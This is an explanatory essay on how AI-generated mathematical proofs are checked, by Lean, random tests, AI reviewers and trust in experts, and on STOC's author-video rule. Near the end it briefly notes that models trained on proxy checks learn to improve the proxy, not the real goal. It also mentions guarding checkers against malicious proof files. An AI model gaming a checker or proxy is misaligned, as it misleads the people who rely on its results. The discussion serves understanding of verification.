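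The gap widens as numbers get longer. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications. Recovering them from their 40-digit product by trying divisors one by one could take up to about 10^20 divisions. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor a number, but multiplying is still easier. The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

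Some correct answers can't be checked quickly. Suppose a chess engine picks a move as the best one. If the move forces checkmate, a proof has to include a good answer to every reply the opponent could make. With 30 legal replies each time, a forced mate in three has 30 × 30 = 900 lines to check, and a forced mate in ten has 30^9, or about 20 trillion. Most good moves don't force mate. To prove that one of them is best, somebody would have to compare it with every alternative through to the end of the game, and nobody knows a short way to do that.

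A "yes" answer to a problem can be easy to check even when a "no" answer is hard to check. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It can prove a "yes" by giving the three numbers, which take two additions to check, but it has no such trio to give for a "no".

### What a proof checker does

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A reader accepts this at a glance, but Lean, the language Alpöge used for the Riemann proof, needs the definition of "even" and the rule for factoring out the 2. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule, so it makes no difference who wrote the proof or how strange its ideas are.

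Formal proofs used to take so much work that mathematicians seldom wrote them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that this changed in the summer of 2026. In September, a group of AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, that human readers had missed.

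Checking a proof can take far less time than finding it, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, then ran two independent checkers on it, which accepted it in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

### What a proof checker misses

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that the claim is the famous problem. For example, suppose someone defines "number" to mean a whole number from zero upwards, then proves in Lean that every number below zero is prime. The theorem is worthless, but Lean will accept the proof because the logic is sound. There are no numbers below zero, so there are no counterexamples.

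The people who verified the Riemann proof therefore had to rule out several ways in which a bad file could pass:

- **An easier statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, as International Business Times reports.
- **A hidden assumption.** Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
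- **A faulty checker.** Several programs checked the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- **Malicious code.** The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof, which couldn't interfere with them.

These checks were fairly straightforward because the Riemann hypothesis is short and Mathlib already contained a formal version of it. Other results need more care. An internal Claude model has also proved a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant that there is no efficient way to calculate a certain sum of products. The paper is 70 pages long, and Anthropic's own documentation says that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). Lean has confirmed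 the formal statements, but somebody still has to check that they express everything the paper says. Hansen's team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

So people still have to understand the question, even if they don't follow the answer. A number theorist can recognise a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a generalist who has never come across the zeta function can't. Outside mathematics, the question may be the hardest part to write down. A hospital that wanted a formal proof that its drug-dosing software was safe would first have to define "safe" for every kind of patient.

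### Where the proofs of autumn 2026 came from

The textbook method for 3SUM takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many computer scientists believed that no method could be substantially faster. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring any overhead. But researchers had used the belief to argue that many other problems were hard too, and some of those problems now have faster methods.

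Claude found the algorithm by accident. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic then shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it, replaced one part with already published results, and extended it to answer questions that arrive one at a time. After they finished writing, another internal model formalised the main results in Lean.

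The central idea is to multiply two tables of numbers while calculating only the entries that somebody wants. The algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips operations that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different formulas and failed. They can now explain why this formula works and where the method stops working. The method needs very long, thin tables and doesn't speed up a more balanced version of the problem. By the standard used here, they follow the solution. Other specialists seem to follow it too, since *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

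OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture reached specialists in a less digested form. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. OpenAI's models produced a proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, so a machine had confirmed the proof a week before most specialists could read it.

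Earlier that month, OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to explain the mathematics in its future papers better. But many at a meeting of leading mathematicians in London on 29 October complained about how AI companies were releasing their results. Hindustan Times describes the companies' recent papers as almost impossible for people to understand.

The Riemann proof is the case where a person did the most to guide the search. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Specialists have since come to understand the main line of the argument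 much better than they understand its central estimate.

All these results came from general language models, not from programs built for one branch of mathematics. The 3SUM result is especially good evidence of breadth, because the model was supposed to be working on cryptography. OpenAI's release of 6 October is also evidence of breadth. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with the same prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. But outsiders can't tell how much extra mathematical training these internal models had, so the results don't show that general ability alone produced their mathematical skill.

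Only about a third of the October results came with formal proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, all from a group without Lean versions. The withdrawals were few, but they suggest why mathematicians want a machine check even when an argument looks good.

### Tests and success in use

Most of what people want from machines isn't a theorem, so they have to rely on tests. A few tests are almost as good as a proof. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a claim that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares

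A(Br) with Cr

The two always match if the claim is true and differ at least half the time if it is false. For example, if C has two columns and its only error is a 9 instead of an 8 in the bottom-right entry, the error shows up whenever the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time. After 20 random lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method needs a billion multiplications, while 20 of these tests need at most 60 million.

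Freivalds could guarantee this because any error in C will show up for at least half of the possible lists. Errors in ordinary software can affect far fewer inputs, so random tests can easily miss them, as with a fault that makes a booking program fail only on 29 February.

Success in use is similar evidence, with real customers doing the testing. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) points out that people trust a chess engine's move because the engine wins, even when grandmasters can't explain the move. A run of wins shows that the engine is strong, but it doesn't show that any particular move was best, because the engine could have made several poor moves and still beaten a weaker opponent.

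Past success is also weak evidence of how a solution will perform in conditions that haven't occurred yet. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge that would collapse in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The bridge has about a 90% chance of going ten years without such a flood (0.99^10 ≈ 0.9). Until one happens, its record would be the same as a sound bridge's. An engineer who understood the design could have found the weakness before anyone built the bridge.

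### AI systems as checkers

Another AI system can read a solution and look for mistakes, which is useful when nobody has a formal proof or a reliable test. Before the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, authors could request a review from a tool built on Google's Gemini that looks for gaps in mathematical arguments. STOC showed these reviews only to the authors and the scheme's organisers, not to the committee that chose the papers.

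Such a tool can catch errors with little effort, but its approval is less reliable than Lean's because a language model judges whether an argument seems right, and it can overlook a false step for the same reasons a person might. AI systems can also make mistakes when they turn ordinary mathematics into formal code. In May 2026, Meta researchers announced that they had formalised 26 textbooks, but according to Quanta Magazine the result was full of errors.

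Using several AI checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose each checker misses 10% of flawed proofs, and the first is given 1,000 of them. It lets 100 past. If a second checker makes unrelated mistakes, it will let only 10 of those past. If it is a copy of the first with the same blind spots, it may let all 100 past, and people will be more confident in the proofs for no good reason.

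### Relying on experts

A generalist who can't run or interpret any of these checks has to decide whom to believe. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that relying on an expert is often rational. If a person has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, that person also has good reasons for it, even without knowing the expert's reasons. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment that none of them could have carried out alone. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

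Hardwig assumed that somebody knew the reasons. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, no number theorist had the usual kind of reasons to believe it, because nobody had worked through the argument. Experts did have good reason to trust Lean. Hardwig's principle still applies, but the relevant experts were people whose confidence came from understanding how proof checkers work, not from understanding the zeros of the zeta function.

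It can be rational to rely on experts, but a layperson still has to choose between them. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose. The table applies them to the Riemann proof.

| Kind of evidence | What outsiders had in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer objections | Millions of lines of code, then a guide written for specialists |
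| Agreement from other experts | A joint statement from the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, and separate checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein |
| Assessments of the experts, including their qualifications | Alpöge's standing as a mathematician, but no decision yet on the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize |
| The experts' interests and biases | An author who works for Anthropic, which floated on the stock market that week |
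| The experts' track record | Earlier results by Alpöge and Claude |

Goldman knew that each kind of evidence has weaknesses, and AI makes some of them worse. A layperson who doesn't understand a debate can still notice which side answers objections quickly and smoothly, but even among people this may show only who is better at debating. It is a much poorer guide to whether a language model is right, because the model can answer any objection fluently either way.

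Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they judged the matter separately. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so a thousand followers add nothing to his own opinion. Dozens of people recompiled the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Recompiling would catch a corrupted file, but if they all used the same faulty checker, they would get the same wrong result. The separately written checkers were therefore better evidence than the number of people who recompiled the proof.

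Assessments and qualifications take time. According to Techno-Science, the Clay Institute won't consider a prize until a solution has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Track records describe the past. A company may release a new model every few months, and the previous model's record doesn't show how the new one behaves. A good record in mathematics also doesn't show that a model is reliable in medicine. Knowing an expert's interests gives people reason to be careful, but Anthropic's stock market listing had no effect on whether the proof was correct.

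Sometimes outsiders have little except these signs to go on. OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a basic part of particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until OpenAI publishes it, outsiders can judge only the committee's reputation and OpenAI's record. Even small outward signs can mislead. News reports said that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which made the work sound even more forbidding. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said he had been joking.

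### Why STOC asks authors for a video

A scientific community could accept correct results that none of its members understand, but the organisers of STOC 2027 have decided against this. Their *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The organisers expect that people who submit such papers couldn't explain their results or answer basic questions about them, which would defeat the purpose of meeting.

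Every paper must therefore come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. Authors can use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but not to generate the presenter. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* (2026) says that reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct proof might be rejected if nobody can explain it.

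The organisers also worried about the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or possibly many more without new rules. Each author can now submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and name their authors. STOC's *Call for Papers* (2026) also requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, and STOC expects reviewers to use it to support their own judgement.

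The video is a sensible way to discourage people from submitting work they haven't tried to understand, but it is a weak test of whether they do understand it. An author can rehearse a script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. A reviewer could learn much more from a short live conversation, for instance by changing one of the assumptions and asking the author which step would fail. Such conversations would be hard to organise for more than a thousand papers.

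Mathematicians have similar worries about the Riemann proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand, according to a report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist whose best-known conjecture AI disproved in October, thinks researchers may be left with the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He adds in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution itself. A checker can't supply the ideas behind a result it confirms, which would help someone solve the next problem.

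### Whether superhuman systems come first where checking is cheap

Developers can also build better systems when solutions are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a mark for every attempt, and a program can mark millions of proofs or chess games. This suggests that AI will surpass human specialists first in fields where solutions are easy to check.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

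AI has tended to surpass people first at tasks where solutions are easy to check. It did so at chess and Go, where the rules decide who won, and then at programming contests and research mathematics. Patience also helps at such tasks, because a system can try a thousand unlikely ideas if it can tell when one has worked. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credits the disproof of Erdős's conjecture partly to the model's "superhuman levels of patience".

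In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar point in a May email, quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Newport compared AI companies to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because their most impressive results come from a few areas that suit the technology.

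AlphaFold doesn't fit the simplest version of the forecast. Checking a new protein structure in a laboratory is slow and expensive, yet AlphaFold became very good at predicting them. Its developers could train it on structures that biologists had already spent decades measuring. Training depends on scoring many answers reliably, either with an easy check or by comparing them with answers already known.

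The first superhuman specialists in the forecast could just as well be general systems with uneven capability, since general models produced the 2026 proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes hypothetical models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

How uneven AI systems' abilities become depends on how well training on one kind of task carries over to others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn this by doing tasks inside real organisations, which limits the pace. Ajeya Cotra asks whether training on games and code might carry over to such work instead, and Narayanan agrees that people should watch for this. The training experiments described earlier showed patchy transfer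 of this kind.

Even in mathematics, an automated check covers only part of what people want. Lean confirms that a proof is correct but doesn't assess whether it is short, clear or useful for other problems. The original Riemann code passed every check even though it was needlessly long. If developers train models only to satisfy a proof checker, they have no reason to expect proofs that people can follow.

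Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle in other fields. Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of practice, each building on the results of the last. If a round takes three minutes, as one check of the Riemann proof did, training takes five hours. If each round is a ten-year trial of a treatment for ageing, training takes 1,000 years, however many patients take part at once. Developers could use a faster sign of success, such as a blood test, but the model would learn to improve the test results, which may not help people live longer.

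Side effects are harder still to detect, because a check covers only what somebody chose to measure. A correct proof can't make another theorem false, but a drug that lowers blood pressure may also damage the liver. If it seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including no such case (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If the harm takes 20 years to appear, a one-year trial won't find it, however many people take part.
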